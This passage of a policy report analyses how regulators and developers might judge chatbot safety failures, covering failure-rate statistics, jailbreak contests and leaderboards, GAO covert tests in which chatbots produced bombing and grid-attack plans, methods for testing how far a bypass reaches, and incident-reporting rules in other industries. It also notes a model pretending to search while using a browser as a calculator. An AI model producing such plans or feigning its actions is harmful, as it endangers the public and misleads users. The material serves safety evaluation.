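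The high threshold also makes it harder for SB 53 to serve its main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while lawmakers are still unsure what to regulate. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. An empty summary wouldn't show whether companies were complying, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had failed to report, or that the serious events had all fallen below the threshold.

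## The view that the failure rate decides

Harm-based laws deal with events one at a time. Supporters of the rate view think this is the wrong approach to a product that answers a billion prompts a day. Such a product will give some prohibited answers however good its safeguards are, and any one of them is weak evidence about its other answers. On this view, regulators should ask how often the safeguards fail and whether that rate is changing. A developer whose chatbot fails once in ten million prompts has done much better than one whose chatbot fails once in a thousand, even if the rarer failure makes the news.

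### What one failure in a million means

Suppose a chatbot gives a prohibited answer to one prompt in a million and handles a billion prompts a day. It then gives about 1,000 prohibited answers daily. A test of 1,000 random prompts would have a 99.9% chance of producing none, so the developer could easily have released the chatbot without ever seeing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

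With 1,000 failures a day, somebody will always have a screenshot to post. How much a screenshot proves depends on how many prompts people tried before they got it. If a tester picks one request at random and the chatbot fails on the first try, the failure rate for such requests is very unlikely to be one in a million. Any rate under 5% would produce that result less than one time in twenty. But people don't usually post the refusals, so readers don't know how many tries were behind a screenshot on social media.

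Clean tests also prove less than people tend to assume. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, for example, the rate is below about 1% with that confidence. Showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a million prompts takes three million clean tests, and somebody has to check every answer.

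The tests must also be a random sample of the requests the claim is about, because testing a chatbot on three million questions about recipes would not show how often it fails on requests for weapons.

Jones and colleagues found a partial way around the shortage of tests. They estimated how often each query would get a harmful answer if sent repeatedly, rather than recording only whether it got one. A refused query is much more worrying if its probability of getting a harmful answer is 1% than if it is one in a billion. They found that the highest probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows. If each probability p is converted to the score −log(−log p), the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They fitted that line to the ten worst queries in a small test and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. Using 900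 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the experiments used older Claude models. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, which stops being true when attackers invent new kinds of attack.

### People who keep trying

Someone who wants a prohibited answer won't stop at one prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1.4%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but fifty attempts have about a 51% chance of at least one success.

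That 1.4% is a real figure from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models. Gray Swan runs jailbreak attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, some in a single message and others over several turns. It publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards (a "break"). The table shows its results for three models released in November 2026, with the formula applied to fifty attempts.

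| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

These failure rates come from deliberate attacks, so multiplying them by a billion daily prompts would greatly overstate the number of failures. They also don't measure how useful the answers were.

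Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from the Arena, a series of public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. Each user message counts as one attempt. In the contest of November 16 to 27, the break rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants have good reason to persist because the relaunched Arena offers $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

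The figures Gray Swan gives with the November contest suggest that the independence assumption is badly wrong. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who sent that many would be practically certain to succeed. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, got a break, and they averaged 133 each. Skill probably explains much of the difference, since people who find a wording that works can reuse it, but many of the others may have given up after a few messages, and some models are harder to break.

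If a prohibited request is worded in a hundred different ways, and one wording always works while the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. Someone who keeps repeating one of the 99 will never succeed, but someone who tries all hundred is certain to, although the formula gives them only a 63% chance. After that, everyone who hears about the working version succeeds on the first try, so the 1% average no longer describes what attackers can do.

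Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability of failure and calculate the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

This matters for Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. The company says the repair blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the failures are random or concentrated in a few kinds of request. If 1% of attempts got through at random, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If the failures all came from a few kinds of request, the few users making those requests would always get through and most others would never do so.

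Attackers can also switch products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several. FAR.AI measures how much it would cost an attacker to break each model reliably, which accounts for attackers learning as they go. In its July tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is probably a better measure of the danger from determined attackers than the per-attempt rate, but it doesn't help estimate how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer.

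### Rates in real use

Measuring failures among ordinary users requires examining real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent in 0.05% of messages. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that the first figure amounts to 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users.

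OpenAI worked with clinicians on detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how the model should respond, then used automated detection to estimate how common they were. Because these conversations are rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimate. Suppose that 5 messages in 10,000 show real signs of suicidal thinking, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 15 messages, 10 of them wrongly, so an uncorrected count would be about three times the true number. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

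These percentages measure how many people may be in danger, not how many answers are bad. OpenAI reported only that an update had cut the rate of bad answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, without giving the original rate. The cut would leave 3.5% of answers bad if the original rate was 10%, but only 0.035% if it was 0.1%.

OpenAI did publish an absolute score for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In that test, 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million people. But even if ChatGPT responded well to 99% of them, 12,000 people a week would get a poor response. Clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is also some doubt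 about which answers should count as failures.

OpenAI has since found a more direct way to estimate how often a model gives bad answers. It replays past conversations with a new model, as it did for the GPT-5.6 harassment figure. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an AI grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast for that behaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7.

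Some forecasts were much worse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the company expected one behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and then found it in 35.2. That behaviour poses little danger, but an error of the same size could matter a great deal for another. Overall, the method was no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the last one, though it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially.

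Williams and colleagues also left a lot of use out of their figures: business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a product could fail nearly 5,000 times daily and still be below that limit.

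### Tolerances borrowed from finance

People can't tell from a published rate when to act. In the workshop paper *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) address this problem with an eight-part test for deciding which AI incidents governments should hear about. They applied it to ten cases, including the Grok images. The test worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, but less well for harm spread thinly over many people, which the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 also handle badly.

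Gomez and colleagues call some of these harms "standing conditions", which are mild but continuing harms across a large population, with no clear start or end. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of undermining the user's own judgement, in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. If a law treats such a condition as an incident, the developer has to keep reporting it indefinitely and the reports soon become meaningless, but otherwise the authorities may never hear about it.

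Banks also can't prevent all fraud, so they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires financial firms to define the point at which a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues want AI developers to monitor standing conditions in the same way. An abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution would trigger a report.

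Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's "possible signs of mental health emergencies" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but aren't the same, so nobody can compare or add their rates. Developers would then have to measure continuously, because the current figures are snapshots. Until they did both, nobody could set sensible tolerances for, say, a sudden jump above the baseline or a smaller rise that lasts.

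Suppose a developer checks a million random replies each week and normally finds about 20 that encourage self-harm. Chance alone will often move the count up or down by four or five, so 25 is no cause for alarm. A count of 40 almost certainly means something has changed. A rule might require a report after one week at 40, or after four weeks at 30. Drug regulators already use statistics to look for unusual patterns in reports of side effects.

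This would catch an update that made a chatbot worse, even if no single conversation attracted attention. But a trigger based on change would miss harm that was there from the start. A chatbot that had mishandled one suicidal user in ten since its launch would show no spike. The rule therefore also needs an absolute limit, which somebody has to set.

Many users who show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking would have had them without ChatGPT, and their number could rise because of a recession or because more people in distress started using the product. A jump in that number is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards got worse. The rate of bad replies to those users would be a better measure of the safeguards.

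### Who sets the rate, and who can check it

Developers currently decide mostly for themselves how much failure to accept. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than earlier models, which amounts to choosing a lower failure rate. Gomez and colleagues warn that if developers start monitoring before they share definitions, each will set its own baseline, and nobody will examine the differences.

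The tolerable failure rate should depend on how severe the failure is. One rude reply in 100,000 hardly matters, but usable instructions for a biological weapon at the same rate would be a disaster. Anyone who sets a tolerable rate therefore has to judge severity first, so the rate view can't replace the severity view.

The failure rate also depends heavily on the definition of a violation and the choice of test prompts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. On its 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, violation rates ranged from under 1% for the two best closed models to 44% for the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download. A developer can also get the failure rate to zero by making a model refuse everything. The index in Artificial Analysis'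 *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

Outsiders can check some of this. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, that the organisation now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Most results stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Such tracking could also reveal a safeguard that had weakened after release, but it can't reveal rare failures. Even if all 542 prompts were hazardous and a model refused every one, the rule of three would only put its failure rate on such prompts below about 0.6%.

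Checking a rate in real use is harder because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to challenge a claim that was off by a factor of twenty, but not one off by a factor of two. An auditor would need access to the developer's records to check a claim more precisely.

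### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot responds badly to one in ten messages from people who show signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI estimates that such messages make up 0.05% of the total, so the chatbot would fail in this way on 5 of every 100,000 messages. That is lower than the 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 that OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.6, and it would look like a minor problem on a chart of overall rates. If millions of new users joined and asked about homework, the rate would fall further, but no one at risk would be safer.

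The obvious remedy is to measure the rate separately for the people most likely to be harmed. Gomez and colleagues similarly suggest rating severity higher when the user is a child or already has psychosis. They point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but don't use this information when they rate incidents.

A low failure rate per message can also be a high rate per person. If a chatbot handled 99.9% of messages well, someone who sent 200 messages would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one bad reply, assuming the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since earlier replies influence later ones. In 2025 OpenAI said it needed to improve its safeguards in long conversations, and it later reported over 95% reliability on a set of long, difficult conversations. A person in crisis who talks to a chatbot for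 hours may face a very different risk from someone who asks it one question.

An overall rate can also hide the loss of a whole layer of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on requests for help with evading biological screening. An early version of the model rarely refused when the outer classifiers were switched off, but every version refused with the full production safeguards on. Testing only the finished product would have shown no failures, even though almost all the protection came from the classifiers. SecureBio found the problem because OpenAI had given it versions with different safeguards removed. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request even without the classifiers.

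The rate view is weakest for answers that are extremely rare and extremely dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, which would help with known dangers. But if a tester gets a chatbot to give usable instructions for a biological weapon, the developer should immediately check whether the same wording works again and what other harmful answers it can produce, rather than wait for enough cases to calculate a rate.

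## Whether one bypass reveals a wider weakness

The strict view would be much easier to defend if one bypass of a chatbot's safeguards usually pointed to many more, because every bad answer would then be a useful warning. If most bypasses are narrow, it makes more sense to grade them and focus on the few that matter.

Tests published in 2026 suggest that whether one bypass reveals a wider weakness depends heavily on the chatbot. A bypass that a skilled person builds for some chatbots often works on many other requests, while testers of other chatbots have found narrow bypasses but no universal ones. A single bad answer can look the same in both cases, so somebody has to send more requests to tell them apart.

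### How to test the reach of a bypass

The simplest check is to send the same request a few hundred more times in fresh conversations with the same settings. If the chatbot refuses 300 times in a row, it rarely fails on that request, and the original answer was probably a random slip.

The tester should also reword the request without changing its meaning. If only the original wording works, the developer may be able to fix the problem by blocking it, but if most rewordings also work, blocking one achieves very little. Translating the request is a harder version of the same check, because a filter trained mainly on English examples may miss the same question in another language. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of models, advises developers to test in several languages.

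Trying the bypass on other prohibited subjects is the most informative step, because it shows whether the bypass is narrow or universal. As a control, the tester should make each new request twice, once plainly and once in the wording of the bypass. If the chatbot refuses the plain request but answers the other, the wording is responsible. If it answers both, no bypass was needed, as when people simply asked Grok to undress women in photographs.

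Testing a bypass on older and newer versions of the model can show how long the weakness has existed and whether an update removed it. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, describes a public bypass developed for the model's predecessor that worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject FAR.AI tested. When an old bypass works this well on a new model, the developer has probably not fixed the underlying weakness.

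The developer can repeat the tests with each safeguard switched off in turn. Outsiders usually can't do this, but they can sometimes see whether a filter rejected a request before the model wrote anything. When Timm and colleagues sent Claude Fable 5 plainly worded harmful requests, a filter rejected all of them at that stage, so the tests don't show whether the model would have refused by itself.

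### The same report about two chatbots

Suppose two libraries each have a chatbot that must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel. Each library receives an identical report from a reader that the chatbot named the murderer in one book, and both librarians run the same tests.

| Test | Chatbot A names the murderer | Chatbot B names the murderer |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, 300 times | 0 | 66 |
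| 20 rewordings, 10 times each | 0 of 200 | 38 of 200 |
| 5 other languages, 20 times each | 0 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| 50 other novels, asked plainly, 5 times each | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| 50 other novels, in the reader's wording, 5 times each | 0 of 250 | 55 of 250, covering 36 novels |
| Previous version, same request, 100 times | 0 | 20 |
| Filter switched off, same request, 100 times | 1 | 24 |

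Chatbot A's answer was a fluke. The model gives a harmful answer about once in a hundred tries, and the filter almost always catches it. This time both failed. It could happen again, but the reader hasn't found anything that other people can use.

Chatbot B has a general weakness. The reader's wording works about 22% of the time, and not just for one book. Plain requests never succeed, so the wording is what defeats the safeguards. The filter offers practically no protection against this wording, since switching it off makes almost no difference. The previous version was about as weak, so the latest update didn't cause the problem.

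Five tries per book were enough to get the endings of 36 of 50 novels. If each try has a 22% chance of success for every book, twenty tries per book would get about 99% of the endings.

The librarians used 1,300 requests for each chatbot, which a computer can send quickly. They could have stopped much earlier with chatbot B, because the first dozen repeats would probably have produced another bad answer.

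### What one success can prove

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning an attack. Two chatbots produced plans for a bombing and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours.

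Every company's product refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but GAO got past these safeguards with commonly known techniques. It then checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

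This is good evidence that all four products could fail in a serious way, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. GAO tested each one only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). For each chatbot, one failure in one test is compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 5%.

The four failures together are stronger evidence than any one of them. If the chatbots' average chance of failing such a test were below about 47%, the chance of all four failing would be less than one in twenty. So a patient investigator with several hours probably had a good chance of bypassing the safeguards of the leading chatbots of that period.

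The tests can't show which chatbot was safest. GAO assigned the bombing and grid scenarios at random and didn't publish which company's product gave which plan. Even if it had, a difference between two chatbots could have come from the scenarios. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and the design of the tests supports that objection.

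GAO also counted a whole series of exchanges as one test. One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, replied that his team still got what it was after, so "those safeguards didn't work". Both accounts can be true. If the company's figures are roughly right, the dangerous material came either from a few answers outside those three groups or from many answers that each looked harmless. A developer that graded each answer separately could miss dangerous material spread across many answers.

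GAO didn't try the same techniques on other prohibited subjects, so its results don't show whether it had found universal bypasses. Common techniques did work, which is a reason to suspect a wider weakness. But the tests took place about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, and all four companies say they have since improved their safeguards.

### A search for universal bypasses

FAR.AI's leaderboard directly measures how widely a bypass works. Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The team tried them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

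Running every attack on every request would have been very expensive, so the team tested attacks in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a subject, then on half of 24 new ones. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests, and FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of them.

A developer that receives a report of a reliable bypass can use the eight-request screen to judge quickly how broadly it works. By the binomial formula, an attack that works on 75% of requests will pass the screen about 97% of the time, while one that works on only 10% will pass about 0.5% of the time.

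The team also sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain words to see how often a chatbot would answer someone who just kept asking. The results for the four newest models, from July 2026, were very uneven.

| Result | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
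| Universal bypasses among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

One bad answer to a plain request did not distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered only one of the 360 plain requests, so a journalist who published either answer would have had much the same story. Yet the team found 249 universal bypasses for Gemini and none for Sol.

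Either answer might also have been misgraded. Automated graders scored the replies, and in a checked sample they wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. A person should read a single suspicious answer before anyone draws conclusions from it.

The graders made more mistakes in the other direction, missing about 24% of real successes. At that error rate, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. Grok and Gemini therefore probably have more universal bypasses than the table shows. But the graders judged only whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were accurate, so some answers may have been useless to an attacker.

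FAR.AI's definition also misses some broad bypasses. The library's chatbot B gave away endings on 22% of attempts, far below the 75% threshold, but a patient reader could eventually get nearly all of them. A model with no universal bypass on the leaderboard could still have this kind of weakness.

### Weaknesses differ by subject

Even the two weak models, Gemini and Grok, resisted random search in biology. Gemini's outer filter rejected at least 97% of plain biology requests before the model answered, and Grok's rejected more than 80%. Gemini's filter let through nearly all plain requests on other subjects. The extra filtering probably explains much of the difference between biology and other subjects, and it makes a bypass for explosives on either model poor evidence of one for biology.

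*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, is unclear on this point. It says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 got harmful information in every subject tested, although the technical report found no universal bypass of Grok 4.5 for biology.

An update can also fix the safeguards for one subject and leave the others vulnerable. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal bypasses for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal bypasses as Grok 4.3, or more. If xAI had retested only the biology requests, the update would have looked successful.

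Within a subject, however, a crude bypass can indicate how well skilled attacks would work. For Grok and Gemini, Timm and colleagues found that the expert's attacks did best in the subjects where random combinations did best, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work across three or more subjects, while the random ones mostly worked in one. So if an amateur happens on a bypass for chemical weapons, the developer should expect a skilled attacker to do better there, and possibly elsewhere.

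### When a search finds nothing

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had made 198,000 attempts to get past its next-generation classifiers. They found narrow bypasses but no universal one. This supports the severity view, because it shows that narrow bypasses can exist without anyone being able to turn them into a universal one, even after a great deal of work.

The number of attempts makes the result look more certain than it is. Testers develop an idea, adjust it and try again, so hundreds of the 198,000 attempts may belong to one idea. If the attempts were independent random tests, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.0015%. If they instead came from 400 ideas with about 500 attempts each, the same rule would show only that fewer than about 0.75% of such ideas lead to a universal bypass. An attacker with a better idea or more time could still succeed.

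FAR.AI's clean results have the same limitation. FAR.AI estimates that anyone using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal bypass of Fable 5 or Sol, if one exists. It gives the same figure for Grok's biology safeguards, because the figure is a statistical limit that depends on how much testing the team did. The figure can't establish whether these safeguards are equally strong, or how much an attacker with other tools would have to spend.

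FAR.AI deliberately didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more to run but can work better against strong safeguards. Its results don't contradict the June bypasses of Fable 5 by Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute, because FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier.

The same limitation helps reconcile FAR.AI's results with GAO's. GAO's investigators could respond to each reply and needed only one usable plan from each chatbot. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and required them to work on most requests in a subject. A chatbot could therefore easily fail GAO's test and still have no universal bypass on FAR.AI's leaderboard. GAO also tested earlier versions of at least some of the products.

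### How much a single case should count

For Grok 4.5, a skilled tester's bypass is strong evidence of a wider weakness. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one subject. The share would be even higher among combinations that had already produced one harmful answer, which are the kind a developer receives in a report. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the overall share was about 46%. For either model, the developer should assume that a reproducible bypass is broad until testing shows otherwise, much as the strict view recommends.

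For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a single bypass is more likely to be narrow, at least if it uses techniques like those FAR.AI tried. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal on either model. This favours grading, because treating each bypass as a sign of general failure would usually be wrong. But a reported technique that is unfamiliar is worth quickly testing on other subjects, because FAR.AI's results don't show how widely a new technique might work.

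These judgements apply to particular versions, and developers have released newer models since July. In Gray Swan's November tests, attacks succeeded more often against Google's Gemini 4 Neon than against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the gap between the companies has lasted. However, the tests measured how often attacks succeed, not how broadly each attack works.

A bad answer to a plain request counts for less than a bypass, whichever model gave it, unless it happens again. Repeating the request and trying a few other subjects will often show whether the chatbot is more like library A's or library B's. Anthropic and the US government could have tested Amazon's bypass this way in June by trying it on a few dozen other prohibited requests.

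## How other product-safety regimes treat a single defect

Once a tester knows that a bad answer repeats, someone has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Regulators of medical devices, household goods, cars, medicines, aircraft and software have faced the same decision for years and also disagree about it. Some want to hear about a fault before it hurts anyone, because small failures can be early signs of large ones. Others limit reports to serious events because their staff can't read everything.

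In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, railways and pesticides. They describe each system along seven dimensions: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made.

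The purpose of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but Wei and Heim found that few systems do both well. Engineers have a good reason not to report a mistake if they expect the report to lead to a fine.

### Medical devices and the recurrence test

If an insulin pump freezes during the night and a nurse replaces it before the patient is harmed, the pump's maker will probably still have to report the event to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

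The current federal rule, the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires a manufacturer to report a device that may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it recurred. The report is due within 30 calendar days of the day the manufacturer learns of the event from any source.

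The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains how to apply this recurrence test. A malfunction is any failure to perform as intended or to meet the device's specifications, which include every claim on the label. The guidance states, "We presume that once the malfunction has occurred it will recur", so the maker doesn't have to work out how likely that is. The maker must report the malfunction if the chance of it leading to a death or serious injury, if it recurred, is more than remote.

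The pump's maker can't avoid a report by showing that the screen freezes only once in a million nights. But it doesn't have to report a scratched case, because a scratch won't kill anyone however often it happens. The test keeps the best part of the strict view, that a fault can be reportable before it hurts anyone, and excludes trivial faults based on severity.

The pump's maker must still report a fault that a technician can correct during routine maintenance if a recurrence would be dangerous. After a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the maker must report each further malfunction of that kind. This duty normally lasts until two years pass without another death or serious injury, or until the maker has good data showing that another is unlikely. When an event calls for urgent action to protect the public, the reporting deadline is five working days instead of 30 days.

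A related rule in the eCFR requires importers to tell the manufacturer about dangerous malfunctions they discover through their own research or testing. A comparable rule for chatbots would cover a bypass that only a tester had used, which AI incident laws in Europe and the United States generally don't cover.

The presumption that a malfunction will recur suits chatbots well, because a heavily used chatbot will soon repeat even a very rare error. Estimating the danger is harder. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a dose may well follow it, but most people who obtain instructions for a weapon won't use them. A developer would have to judge whether the chance of a death was remote, and the FDA's test offers little help when the danger depends on deliberate misuse.

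The test also covers only physical harm. For the FDA, an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage. A fake nude image of a classmate wouldn't qualify. Wei and Heim found that most safety reporting systems also leave out violations of people's rights.

### Consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC, is stricter about time. Makers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer products must report possible hazards within 24 hours. According to CPSC's *How Can My Company Report a Potentially Defective or Hazardous Product?*, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies once a company has information that reasonably supports one of these conclusions:

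- the product breaks a safety rule
- it has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury
- it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death

A company may have to report a defect even if nobody has been hurt. If it is truly unsure whether to report, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days, but the commission advises "when in doubt, report".

Companies can accept such a low threshold partly because a report commits them to little. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows a company to deny in its report that the product is defective. The commission must generally keep the report confidential unless it takes legal action, reaches a settlement, publishes a safety finding or gets the company's consent. Its staff decide whether the product needs a recall or another correction, and many reports lead to no action.

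A procedure like this might have helped in June 2026. Anthropic could have filed Amazon's finding within a day, with a note explaining why it considered the bypass minor, and officials could have tested that claim before deciding what to do. They would also have received the evidence from the company instead of hearing about it in a phone call. The drawback is that the reports are secret, so people choosing a chatbot couldn't look up how many hazards its maker had reported, just as people buying a cot can't.

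### Vehicles

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*49 C.F.R. PART 573*), American vehicle makers must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. *FMVSR INTERPRETATION* (Carter, 1971), an NHTSA letter, replied to the truck maker International Harvester, which wanted 15 days.

The manufacturer has a lot of control over when the five days begin, which weakens this rule. NHTSA can also determine that a defect exists, but it needs information from the manufacturer. Wei and Heim cite research on manufacturers that denied defects existed and answered the agency in misleading language. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for exactly the problems NHTSA had identified. Anthropic's promise to tell officials about "significant" bypasses leaves it with similar freedom.

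In 2021 NHTSA added an order for automated driving that gives companies much less to decide. It covers self-driving cars and also "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays attentive. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current triggers. A company must report within five days if the system was on during a crash, or in the 30 seconds before it, and the crash did any of the following:

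- killed someone or sent someone to hospital
- set off an air bag
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- left a self-driving car needing a tow

Less serious self-driving car crashes go into monthly reports if they caused property damage and meet other conditions, such as expected damage of more than $1,000.

A customer's complaint or a newspaper story is enough to require a report, even if the company hasn't confirmed that the crash happened or found that its system caused it. NHTSA chose a broad, objective definition to leave companies fewer judgement calls. It publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details and some business secrets.

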